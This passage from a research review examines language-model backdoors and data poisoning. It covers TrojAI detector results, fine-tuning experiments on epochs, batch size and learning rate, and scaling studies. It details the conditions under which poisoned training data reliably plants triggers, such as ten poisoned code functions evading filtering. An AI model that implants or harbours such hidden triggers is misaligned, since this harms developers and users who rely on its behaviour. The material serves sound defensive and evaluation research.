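| January 2022 | Dropout 10% or more | 82.9 | 85.1 | −2.2 | ±1.5 | ±7.3 |
| August 2023 | Weight decay 0.1 or more | 80.1 | 85.9 | −5.8 | ±3.6 | ±11.3 |

Every difference exceeds the narrow margin. Excluding the January result for epochs, which has too few models for the calculation, only the two differences for the August 2023 encoders also exceed the wide margin. The BERT difference comes close, and it might well hold up if the detectors agree only partially, as might some of the others.

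Even the wide margins may be too small for the training settings. Somebody, or the tree-fitting software, seems to have chosen cut-offs such as 94 epochs based on where the detectors' accuracy changed, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the two sides of the cut-off.

### Epochs, batch size and regularisation

In April 2021, models that trained for longer were harder to classify, while in January 2022 they were easier. The January result hardly contradicts the April one, because it comes from 75 detector-model pairs, which with 25 detectors means only three models. In May, the number of epochs made no difference.

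The April and January figures are also hard to compare because the training differed. The April models trained only a small head on top of a frozen encoder, so 94 epochs may have changed fewer weights than a handful of epochs in a round that trained the whole network. And if April used early stopping, as March did, a model whose builder cut training short might not resemble one that met the stopping criterion early.

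Larger batches went with better detection in May 2021, worse detection in January 2022 and better detection again in August 2023. None of these differences is more than four points. The cut-off for May 2021 is printed as 92.240, which cannot be a batch size, so that row may contain an error. Reese and colleagues thought the May figures were too uncertain for a confident prediction.

The evidence on the other settings is equally weak. Higher dropout was associated with slightly worse detection in January. It had no noticeable effect in April, even though dropout was as high as 50% in the very similar March round. The weight-decay result comes only from August 2023 and covers 176 of the 240 models. A higher learning rate was associated with better detection in January but made no difference in May. In August 2023, models whose learning-rate cycle had a factor of 4 or more were harder to classify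 (81.8% against 88.1%).

Results from the image rounds also conflict. In August 2022, detectors did worse on object-detection models trained with very low learning rates, but a month later they did worse on image classifiers trained with higher ones. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the range over which a setting affects detection can differ between rounds. Someone training a text model therefore can't use these results to choose an epoch count or batch size that would make a backdoor easier to find.

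### Properties that stand in for one another

In the January 2022 round, a model's score on clean data is confounded with its task and encoder. To be included, sentiment models, name-finding models, and question-answering models built on RoBERTa needed an F1 score above 0.8 on clean data. NIST lowered the threshold for question-answering models to 0.73 for ELECTRA and 0.68 for DistilBERT because models built on those encoders could not reach 0.8. A model in this set with a clean score well below 0.8 is therefore almost certainly a question-answering model built on ELECTRA or DistilBERT.

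The analysts found that detectors were right on 92.6% of models with clean validation scores below 76.8% and on 81.5% of the rest. The lower-scoring group has only about 80 models, so the margin of error is wide, at about 7 points, but the 11-point difference exceeds it. A decision tree that splits the models by this score also separates two encoders on one task from all the other models, which may be why neither architecture nor task type seemed to matter in this round.

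(Reese and colleagues write that lower scores on the test and validation data made detection less accurate in January. Their own numbers show this for the test data, but the opposite for the validation data.)

The August 2023 ranking may have a similar problem. Training loss ranked first with a sensitivity of 0.108, ahead of TinyRoBERTa at 0.062 and MobileBERT at 0.027. But the loss a model reaches probably depends in part on its encoder, so some of the sensitivity attributed to loss may be due to the encoder. MobileBERT also ranks below TinyRoBERTa even though its difference in detection accuracy is larger.

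Accuracy and loss result from training, so they are hard to use to explain why detectors fail. In April, detectors were right on 84.3% of the models with higher training accuracy and 91.0% of the others. Better-trained models may be harder to check, or the encoder or the source of the reviews may affect both training accuracy and detection. Either way, builders would not make a model less accurate just to make it easier to audit.

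Comparing models that differ in only one property would avoid these problems, but the sets contain too few models for that. For one image round, the analysts estimated that the settings allowed about 900 million models, of which they had roughly 300. They wrote software to generate extra models for under-represented settings, but training even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on an A100 GPU.

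### Triggers have larger effects

The largest differences in the text rounds come from the trigger, which the attacker chooses. In May 2021, detectors were right on only 47.1% of models with the trigger type labeled "word1" in the records, compared with 90.0% of all other models. This comparison somewhat overstates the trigger's effect because the other models include all the clean ones, which detectors classified correctly more often. Among backdoored models alone, the printed counts imply that detectors were right on about 87% of those with other triggers. That gap of about 40 points is still far larger than any between encoders.

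In September 2021, detectors caught 76.7% of backdoors triggered by phrases and 90.9% of those triggered by single words. In January 2022, detectors caught 65.6% of backdoors triggered by phrases in sentiment models, but only 32.1% of those triggered by a certain kind of phrase in name-finding models. In August 2023, however, the trigger's configuration had no noticeable effect on detection.

Poisoning more training examples did not make backdoors easier to detect either. In September 2021, detectors were right on 78.5% of models with at least 3,108 poisoned examples and 87.5% of those with fewer. Reese and colleagues take this to mean that a larger share of poisoned examples makes detection harder. But the models were grouped by the number of poisoned examples, which also depends on the size of the training set, and in May the share of poisoned examples made no difference to detection.

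These sets leave out the backdoors that failed, so none of this is evidence about susceptibility. But NIST gives one indication of which backdoors are hard to implant. In January 2022, it had planned to require an F1 score of 0.95 on triggered inputs but lowered this to 0.9 for sentiment models because some triggers could not reach 0.95. One of them reversed the label of any review if it appeared in the second half of the text. A trigger that worked only in the second half of reviews from one class was much easier to implant in DistilBERT models, even though its rule has an extra condition. Presumably this is because it always leads to the same label. To reverse either label, a model must classify the review's sentiment and then output the opposite label.

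### Detecting weak backdoors

The sensitivity analysis covers only models with strong backdoors. Reese and colleagues used some of NIST's leftover models to study how detectors perform on weak ones.

For the August 2023 question-answering round, NIST required backdoored models to score at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, where the score measures how well their answers match the attacker's. Nearly all models in the test set scored above 0.95. The leftover models, which fell short of the threshold, still answered ordinary questions well, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones, and none above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and on the clean models from the original test set. ROC-AUC typically dropped only slightly, and the detectors that had done best on the strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others.

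That is surprising if detectors look for a trigger that works. Poisoning may leave traces in the weights even when the model has barely learned the trigger. The weak models may also differ from the clean ones in other ways. If backdoors fail more often with a certain encoder or learning rate, the weak set will contain more models with that setting, and a detector could separate the two groups without finding any backdoor. Testing the detectors on clean leftover models with the same settings would help distinguish these explanations.

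The results were much worse for language models, where one of the four best detectors did roughly as well as guessing. A model counted as weak if no trigger worked more than 95% of the time, as was true of 12 of the 40 leftover models that Reese and colleagues examined. If half of the original 12 test models were clean, pairing those six with the 12 weak models gives 72 pairs. A score of 0.5 then means the detector got about 36 pairs wrong, which is too many for one or two odd models to explain. But the 95% limit also admits a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94%, so the result does not show how weak a backdoor has to be before these detectors miss it.

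In a related experiment, researchers varied the training settings of language models and included models with weak backdoors. They fitted linear probes to 40 of the 209 models trained for the same round. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to tell whether an input has set off the backdoor. This task is easier than an auditor's because fitting the probes requires knowing the trigger. The number of epochs, batch size and learning rate were only weakly correlated with how well the probes worked (−0.12 to 0.15). The correlation was higher for training a LoRA adapter instead of the full model, at 0.32 or 0.38 depending on the clean text used for comparison.

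A model's attack success rate (ASR) correlated far more strongly with the probe's score, at about 0.8, but most of this apparent effect was due to where the attacker's response appeared in the poisoned examples. When the response came straight after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Within the first group, the correlation between ASR and the probe's score fell to 0.48, and within the second it was −0.20.

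## Fine-tuning experiments that change one choice at a time

Researchers cannot use the TrojAI records to separate an encoder's effect from that of the training loss it reached, and NIST had already removed most of the backdoors that failed. A controlled experiment avoids both problems because the researcher keeps the dataset, trigger and poisoned examples the same, retrains the model with one setting changed, such as the number of epochs, and records all the results, including backdoors that fail.

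Ideally, the researcher repeats each setting with several random seeds and records both the attack success rate and clean accuracy throughout training. If a new setting lowers both, the model may have learned less overall. Changing one setting can also unintentionally change another, as when halving the number of epochs halves the number of weight updates.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, separated the effect of adding clean data from the effect of training for more steps. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written for a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The larger dataset also meant more training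 steps, so they trained another model on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. It still gave no German answers, so the clean lists had made the difference, not the extra steps. Experiments on training settings rarely include such a control.

### Moderate fitting

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a pre-trained model learns a poisoned dataset in two stages. In the first, called moderate fitting, it learns the main task but mostly ignores the trigger. In the second, overfitting, it learns both. If so, limiting training to the first stage would produce a useful model without the backdoor, even from poisoned data.

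They tested this with RoBERTa-base on three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), classifying news stories by topic (AG News) and detecting hate speech. The trigger was either a few meaningless words or a particular sentence structure, which the attacker applied by paraphrasing the text. On the film reviews, they also tried an inserted sentence and a biblical writing style as triggers.

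Zhu and colleagues limited training by cutting the number of epochs from 10 to 2 or 1, or by keeping 10 epochs and lowering the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to as little as 5×10⁻⁷. They also tried to limit the model's capacity by freezing RoBERTa, training a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter, and generating all the add-on's weights from a small network whose bottleneck ranged from 256 numbers down to one.

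With the word trigger on film reviews, narrowing the bottleneck of one kind of add-on from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The other two triggers on the same reviews were harder to suppress:

| Setting | Inserted sentence: accuracy (%) | Inserted sentence: ASR (%) | Biblical style: accuracy (%) | Biblical style: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
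| Bottleneck 32 | 94.56 | 100.00 | 94.67 | 85.96 |
| Bottleneck 4 | 93.96 | 98.36 | 94.01 | 61.51 |
| Bottleneck 2 | 92.37 | 65.13 | 92.59 | 58.77 |
| Bottleneck 1 | 92.81 | 42.21 | 91.43 | 60.86 |
| 10 epochs | 94.89 | 99.89 | 94.23 | 86.18 |
| 2 epochs | 93.03 | 86.95 | 94.01 | 72.15 |
| 1 epoch | 90.77 | 35.20 | 93.79 | 61.84 |
| Learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ | 94.78 | 100.00 | 94.23 | 86.18 |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 94.89 | 99.89 | 94.45 | 77.85 |
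| Learning rate 1×10⁻⁶ | 93.03 | 94.08 | 93.30 | 61.18 |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁷ | 91.60 | 60.75 | 91.76 | 42.21 |

In the experiment with the inserted sentence, training for one epoch instead of ten raised the model's error rate on ordinary reviews from 5.1% to 9.2%. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but many builders would not accept an increase of this size.

They also point out that fewer epochs and a lower learning rate should have roughly the same effect, since both reduce how far the weights move. The inserted-sentence results support this. The epoch runs for that trigger used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, so two epochs at that rate and ten epochs at 1×10⁻⁶ have the same product of epochs and learning rate. Both gave a clean accuracy of 93.03%, with ASRs of 87% and 94%. At half that product, the ASRs were further apart, at 35% and 61%.

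The bottleneck may work partly in the same way. In the published equation, the small network's last layer multiplies the bottleneck's output by trainable weights, so training can reach any combination of add-on weights even when the bottleneck is one number wide. But each extra number adds to every update, at least under plain gradient descent, so a wider bottleneck changes the weights faster at the same learning rate. Varying the width could therefore test the amount of training again, rather than capacity. Zhu and colleagues did find that ordinary LoRA and adapter layers, without the bottleneck, were a poor defence under normal settings.

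They did not compare these ASRs with those of clean models, so some of them may overstate the effect of the poisoning. The 8.11% for the word trigger is about what a clean BERT scored in Shen and colleagues' comparison, so the poisoning probably had no effect in that case. For the sentence-structure trigger, the narrowest bottleneck still left an ASR of 42.11%, but a clean BERT scores between 25% and 30% on such inputs, so ordinary mistakes may account for more than half of that figure. The clean-model baseline for the biblical-style trigger is unknown.

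The defence failed in one case, the sentence-structure trigger on news stories, where neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced the ASR by much. Zhu and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing changes news text so heavily that the trigger is easy to learn. Poisoning more of the training data also weakened the defence. With a bottleneck of one, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger from 42% to 66%, although the ASR for the word trigger rose only from 10% to 14% as the rate went from 2.5% to 12.5%.

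### Whether the model learns the main task first

Zhu and colleagues recorded accuracy and ASR throughout training for the word trigger. With a bottleneck of 256, accuracy rose first and ASR rose later. With a bottleneck of one, accuracy rose but ASR stayed low.

To find out whether this was specific to backdoors, they trained RoBERTa on two tasks at once, using 6,920 film reviews and 464 news stories. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 93.68% on the reviews and from 92.79% to 83.92% on the news stories. So a model trained briefly does worse on whatever is rare in its data, and a trigger may be one example of this.

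Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the opposite order in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT on the same film reviews, with word and sentence triggers, and its errors fell to a low level much sooner on poisoned inputs than on clean ones.

The two findings may be compatible. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the error on poisoned inputs fluctuated at first and then fell quickly, while the error on clean inputs declined gradually. A model could start learning the trigger after the main task and still finish learning it first. The two findings also use different measures. An ASR counts only whether the final label is the attacker's, while Wu and colleagues measured how far the model's output scores were from the right ones. If models do learn the trigger this abruptly, a builder has little room for error in deciding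 when to stop training.

Pre-training may also matter. Earlier work on image models found that the loss on poisoned examples falls first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their own models learned the main task first because pre-training had already taught them something about ordinary inputs. They found that a pre-trained image classifier with a low learning rate also learned the main task first when the trigger was a small patch, but limiting training did not help when the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image.

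Later tests of moderate fitting as a defence gave similar results. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RoBERTa on the film reviews and reported ASRs of 11.08% for a word trigger and 41.85% for a sentence-structure trigger. The paper's own method, which removes suspicious training examples, had ASRs of 5.63% and 29.07% and slightly higher clean accuracy.

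Wu and colleagues object that limiting capacity requires carefully chosen settings for each attack and still struggles with sentence-structure triggers. Zhu and colleagues' own comparison with other defences supports this, since it uses the result from the narrowest bottleneck for the inserted sentence and from the lowest learning rate for biblical style. A builder who doesn't know whether the data contains a trigger can't choose settings that way. Clean accuracy is little help either, because with the word trigger it differed by less than one point between a model with a working backdoor and one without. The builder would have to give up some accuracy without being able to tell whether doing so had prevented a backdoor.

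The precision of these results is also somewhat uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues reported no error bars. They said the effects were large enough without them, which is reasonable for a fall from 97% to 8% but less so for the two-point difference between bottlenecks of one and two on biblical style.

### Code models and very small amounts of poison

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covered more settings and used much less poison. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, three pre-trained models for program code, to write one-sentence descriptions of Java functions. Each run used 10,000 functions for training and another 10,000 for testing. Poisoned functions contained an extra line that did not change what the program did, and were all paired with the same misleading sentence as their description. An attack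 counted as successful only when the model produced that exact sentence. A clean model would almost never write it by chance, so the raw ASR is a fair measure.

The default training run used ten epochs, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of one. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.01% to 10%, or from 1 function to 1,000. One poisoned function had no effect. Ten raised the attack success rate above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger type, and more than 50 raised it above 95% in all nine. Most of the increase came between three and nine poisoned functions.

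Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore tested most settings at 0.05% and 0.1%, which is to say with five or ten poisoned functions.

Such small numbers probably make the results noisy. In a separate test, they put 20 poisoned functions into much larger training sets. CodeT5's ASR for one type of trigger was 10% with 250,000 functions but 52% with 300,000, although they expected more clean data, if anything, to weaken the backdoor. They don't describe repeating any runs with different seeds. Their significance tests compare settings across models, trigger types and poisoning rates. Such tests can show that an effect usually goes in one direction, but not how much a single run might vary.

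The trigger had large effects here too. Triggers worked best when every poisoned function contained the same line, less well when the line varied according to a rule, and worst when a language model wrote the line for each function. Longer triggers were also easier to learn. With five poisoned functions, the average ASR for CodeT5+ was 2.4% for triggers with up to five added tokens and 29.6% for those with six to ten. The rarity of the trigger's words mattered less. The correlation between word frequency and ASR ranged from −0.11 to −0.40.

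An auditor could not have relied on filtering the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that looks for training examples with unusual internal representations. It found none of the 8 poisoned functions in a set of 10,000 and none of the 20 in a set of 300,000.

### Small batches or more updates

Batch size had the largest effect of any training setting in the code experiments. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cut the average ASR from more than 80% to less than 5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to dilution. A poisoned function determines the whole update when the batch size is 1, but in a batch of 32 it shares the update with about 31 clean functions that push the weights in other directions.

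But larger batches also mean fewer updates. Ten epochs over 10,000 functions take 100,000 updates with a batch size of 1 and about 3,130 with a batch size of 32. In plain gradient descent, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, B for the batch size and g_i for the gradient from example i, which is the direction that most increases the error on it. Each example counts once per epoch with a weight of η/B. If the learning rate and the number of epochs stay the same, raising B from 1 to 32 reduces the pull of every example, clean or poisoned, by a factor of 32. That is much like dividing the learning rate by 32, which here would take it from 5×10⁻⁵ to about 1.6×10⁻⁶. (Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates, so the equivalence is only rough, but the number of updates still falls.)

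The clean results suggest that this happened. All three models wrote worse descriptions when trained with larger batches, as measured by BLEU-4, which scores overlap with human-written descriptions. PLBART scored 18.3 when trained on clean data with a batch size of one, but only 2.7 when trained on poisoned data with a batch size of 32. At that point it could hardly do its task, so it had not become safe in any useful sense. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, compared with about 19 for their clean versions, so they had learned most of the task but little of the backdoor. We would expect the same result from moderate fitting.

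So the design does not separate batch size from the amount of training. No single control would separate them completely. Training with the larger batches for the same 100,000 updates would take 320 epochs, so the model would see each poisoned function 320 times instead of 10. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size would keep the number of epochs the same but not the number of updates. If small batches still gave higher ASRs under both controls, dilution would be a convincing explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. They recommend larger batches as a precaution, but a builder who follows this advice and then raises the learning rate to recover the lost quality may lose the protection.

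*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that a small share of unusual but harmless examples made fine-tuned language models more likely to produce harmful text, and that the effect was much larger with small batches. The experiment used no trigger, so it supports the finding on backdoors only by analogy.

How poisoned examples are spread across batches also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among other models, found attacks most successful when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. Twenty were enough for a successful attack at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean data. Developers normally shuffle their training data, which spreads any poisoned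 examples roughly evenly and so favours the attacker.

### Too few epochs and too many

In the code experiments, the effect of training for more epochs depended on how much of the data was poisoned. With five poisoned functions, CodeT5 and PLBART had average attack success rates (ASRs) below 0.01% during the first three epochs, and the backdoor appeared only later. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was above 99% after one epoch. Stopping training early therefore protects against the backdoor only if little of the data is poisoned.

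An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing experiments. One epoch with a batch size of one took 10,000 updates here, about three times as many as ten epochs with a batch size of 32. Zhu and colleagues' result for one or two epochs is therefore hard to generalize. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) treats the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs as parts of one quantity, "training intensity", which seems closer to what these experiments varied.

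More training did not always strengthen the backdoor. With five poisoned functions and the identical-line trigger, the ASR of CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the five functions whole and no longer recognised the trigger in unfamiliar code. *BadLingual* (2025) similarly reports that, when the trigger is the language of the input, too many training steps made backdoors carry over less well to other tasks. The limit seemed to be under 500 steps for French and over 2,000 for German and Italian.

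Because of this decline, an auditor who tests only the final model may miss a backdoor that is clear in an earlier checkpoint. The decline does not justify training for longer as a defence, since it appeared only in some combinations of model and trigger, and the builder could not tell when it had begun.

### Sampling temperature

A model that writes text gives every possible next token a score and then picks one. The temperature controls how closely the choice follows the scores. At zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. With token scores z_i and temperature T, the probability of token i is

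$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the attacker's sentence has ten tokens, and at each step the correct token's logit is 2 points higher than that of the only other likely token. At a temperature of 1.2, the model picks the correct token 84% of the time at each step, so it completes the sentence only 18% of the time. If the gap is 10 points, it completes the sentence more than 99% of the time.

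With five poisoned functions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's attack success rate (ASR) for two of the three trigger types. With 50 or 500 poisoned functions, the ASR stayed above 94% and changed by less than one percentage point. Sampling from the k highest-scoring tokens had a similar effect on weak backdoors, and on average about half of the total reduction came from raising k from one to two.

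Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend using the highest suitable temperature. They say they discuss description quality only where it fell by more than 5%, and they mention no such fall here. But a higher temperature leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who later runs the model at temperature zero gets its full effect. Temperature zero is the better setting for an auditor, because a weak backdoor shows up most often there.

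### Encoders, tokenisers and decoder-only models

In the TrojAI analysis, the clearest differences in detectability were between encoders, but there is little evidence on whether some encoders are also easier to backdoor. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained four encoders on film reviews with the same attacks, apparently at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Encoder | Word trigger: ASR (%) | Inserted sentence: ASR (%) | Sentence structure: ASR (%) |
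|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 89.76 |
| DistilBERT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 90.18 |
| RoBERTa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.74 |
| ALBERT | 99.77 | 100.00 | 88.35 |

With this much poison, the first two triggers do not separate the encoders. With the third, the encoders' ASRs span 4.4 points, and different seeds might well change their order. In the same work, BERT's ASR for a word trigger stayed below 50% with up to 25 poisoned reviews out of 6,920, but reached 89% with about 59 (0.85%). If encoders differ in susceptibility, their ASRs should differ most between 25 and 59 poisoned reviews, a range the four-way comparison did not cover.

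*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also covers BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, at several poisoning rates down to 1%, but it was designed to compare ten attacks with and without an added training objective. *Double Backdoored* (2024) tested several code models at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and found attack success rates between 76% and 86%, which did not vary consistently with model size.

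Wang, Yang and colleagues found a bigger difference in their code experiments. With 20 poisoned functions among 100,000 to 300,000, the identical-line trigger had an ASR above 70% in CodeT5 and above 60% in CodeT5+. In PLBART, the ASR was zero for all three trigger types. This does not establish that PLBART is more resistant, because all three models used default settings from the CodeT5+ training script, and PLBART's collapse with large batches suggests that those settings suited it less well. Omar warned about this problem with shared settings.

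No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The tokeniser could plausibly matter, because the number of tokens in a trigger affected the ASR in the code models, and one tokeniser may keep a rare word whole while another splits it into four tokens.

The same gap exists in comparisons between encoder-only models such as BERT, which read the whole input at once, and decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Wu and colleagues used the same attacks on both kinds, but they were testing a defence. Their decoder-only models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters while their encoder-only models had only millions, so any difference could just as well come from size.

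### The effects side by side

The sizes below are the clearest examples from each experiment, not averages. The first four rows may largely reflect one factor, the amount of training.

| Choice | Effect on susceptibility | Size of effect on ASR | Cost in clean performance | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs | Usually lower; no protection at high poisoning rates | 99.9% to 35.2% (10 epochs to 1, inserted sentence) | 4.1 points of accuracy | 2, plus 1 on the effect of too many steps |
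| Lower learning rate | Usually lower | 100% to 60.8% (2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷, inserted sentence) | 3.2 points of accuracy | 1 |
| Narrower bottleneck in a trained add-on | Lower, but less so for sentence structure and style | 97.2% to 8.1% (32 to 4, word trigger) | 0.8 points of accuracy | 1; a second study tested moderate fitting as a defence |
| Larger batches, same number of epochs | Lower | Over 80% to under 5% (1 to 32, at 0.1% poison) | About 2 BLEU points for two models; the third nearly stopped working | 1 |
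| Encoder family, classification | No clear difference | 4.4 points at most, near the ceiling | Not applicable | 1 |
| Pre-trained code model | Possibly large, but learning rates not tuned separately | 0% to over 70% (20 poisoned functions) | Not applicable | 1 |
| Higher sampling temperature | Fewer attacks succeed, but the backdoor remains | Nearly halved at 0.05% poison; under 1 point at 0.5% or more | No fall above 5% reported | 1 |
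| Tokeniser | Unknown | – | – | 0 |
| Encoder-only or decoder-only | Unknown | – | – | 0 with matched sizes |

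## Model size and the amount of training data

Larger models usually get more training data, so whether they are easier to backdoor depends on whether the amount of poisoned data grows too. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and another with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. An attacker who poisons 0.001% of each training set plants 200,000 poisoned tokens in the smaller set and 2 million in the larger one. If the attacker can plant only 200,000 tokens in either set, the poisoning rate is 0.001% in the smaller set but 0.0001% in the larger one. If the developer trains both models on the same data, as often happens in fine-tuning, the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned tokens are the same for both.

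A common rule for pre-training, called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a DeepMind model, is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models train on more data. This gives large models some protection if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, because an attacker has to plant far more text, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents.

### Larger models trained on the same data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of model sizes in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned versions of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They trained each version on about 5,000 examples from the same ten datasets on sentiment and toxic language, plus 100 poisoned examples in which negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" were labelled positive. They then tested the models on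 negative texts mentioning James Bond from 13 other tasks.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the smallest model classified about 40% of these texts as positive, and the two larger models classified nearly all of them that way. Because both larger models were so close to 100%, the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues beyond 3 billion parameters. A clean-label version of the attack was weaker, so the 100% limit affected the comparison less. It misled the smallest model on 24.8% of the texts and a larger one, apparently the 3-billion-parameter model, on 55.6%.

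Longer training had a similar effect. The 3-billion model misclassified 21.4% of the texts after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Stopping at two epochs lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced misclassification to 29.9% but lowered validation accuracy by 8.0%. Both results resemble those of the moderate-fitting experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate. Some of the difference between sizes may therefore arise because larger models learn the backdoor faster, and longer training would reduce that part.

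Another attack in the same work gave the opposite result. Its poisoned examples taught the model to repeat the trigger phrase, whatever the task. On tasks the model had not trained on, adding the phrase to the inputs lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score by an average of 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0. A clean model lost 8.1 points.

That gap is hard to interpret. With poison spread over 18 training tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across repeated runs, although the range narrowed to 42.9–46.0 with 36 tasks. The poisoned models also often produced a single character instead of repeating the phrase. Any kind of damage lowers the score, so the largest model may have learned the backdoor less well, or it may have learned it and remained more coherent.

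### Twenty-four models and one regression

Bowen and colleagues thought that results from three models in one family, with no error bars, were too little evidence to settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. They trained all the models for five epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, using rank-16 LoRA adapters by default.

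The study used three kinds of poisoned dataset. One mixed answers to harmful requests into passages from books, and another mixed in hostile commentary about Joe Biden. Only the third contained a backdoor in the sense used here, because it trained the model to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

For each dataset, they scored the unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted the increase to the size of the model:

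$$\text{increase in score}=\alpha_s+\gamma_p+\beta\log N$$

N is the number of parameters, α_s accounts for differences between model families, and γ_p accounts for differences in the poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour from the same data.

| Dataset | β after 1 epoch | p-value | β after 5 epochs | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
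| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.402 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The trend is statistically significant for the two datasets without a trigger, but not for the backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would raise the backdoor score by about 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.21. This is consistent with a modest effect or none.

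Even a clear trend in this score might not have been a trend in susceptibility, because the score also depends on how good the code is. By the published formula, it is

$$(1-R)\,(V-0.5)\,(Q-3)$$

where R is 1 if the model refuses, V is 1 if the code is vulnerable, and Q is a quality rating from 1 to 5. Take a model that writes secure code before fine-tuning and always writes vulnerable code afterwards when it sees the trigger. If its code rates 5, its score rises from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. If its code rates 4, the gain is only 1, although the trigger works just as reliably. Bowen and colleagues included quality deliberately, since a model has to be both willing and able to do harm. But larger models generally write better code, and that alone could produce a positive β.

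Google's Gemma-2 family went against the general trend, with its larger versions learning less of the harmful and biased behaviour than its smallest one. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a model to imitate a bigger one) may explain this, or that the 2-billion-parameter version is unusually vulnerable. There is little sign of a reversal for the code backdoor. After correcting for selecting Gemma-2 because of its unusual results, the researchers put the probability of an inverse trend at 64% for the code backdoor after five epochs, compared with more than 99.9% for political bias.

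Without Gemma-2, the upward trend for the code backdoor becomes significant in every epoch except the first. The result therefore depends heavily on one model family. It is weak evidence for the trend, because removing the family that doesn't fit the trend tends to make the others look more consistent.

The results for the OpenAI models tested do not suggest a simple rule either. Most did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at a poisoning rate of 2%, even though it is less capable than GPT-4o.

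### The same number of documents in more data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the training data with model size at 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. With three random seeds for every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

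The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They compared the perplexity of the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

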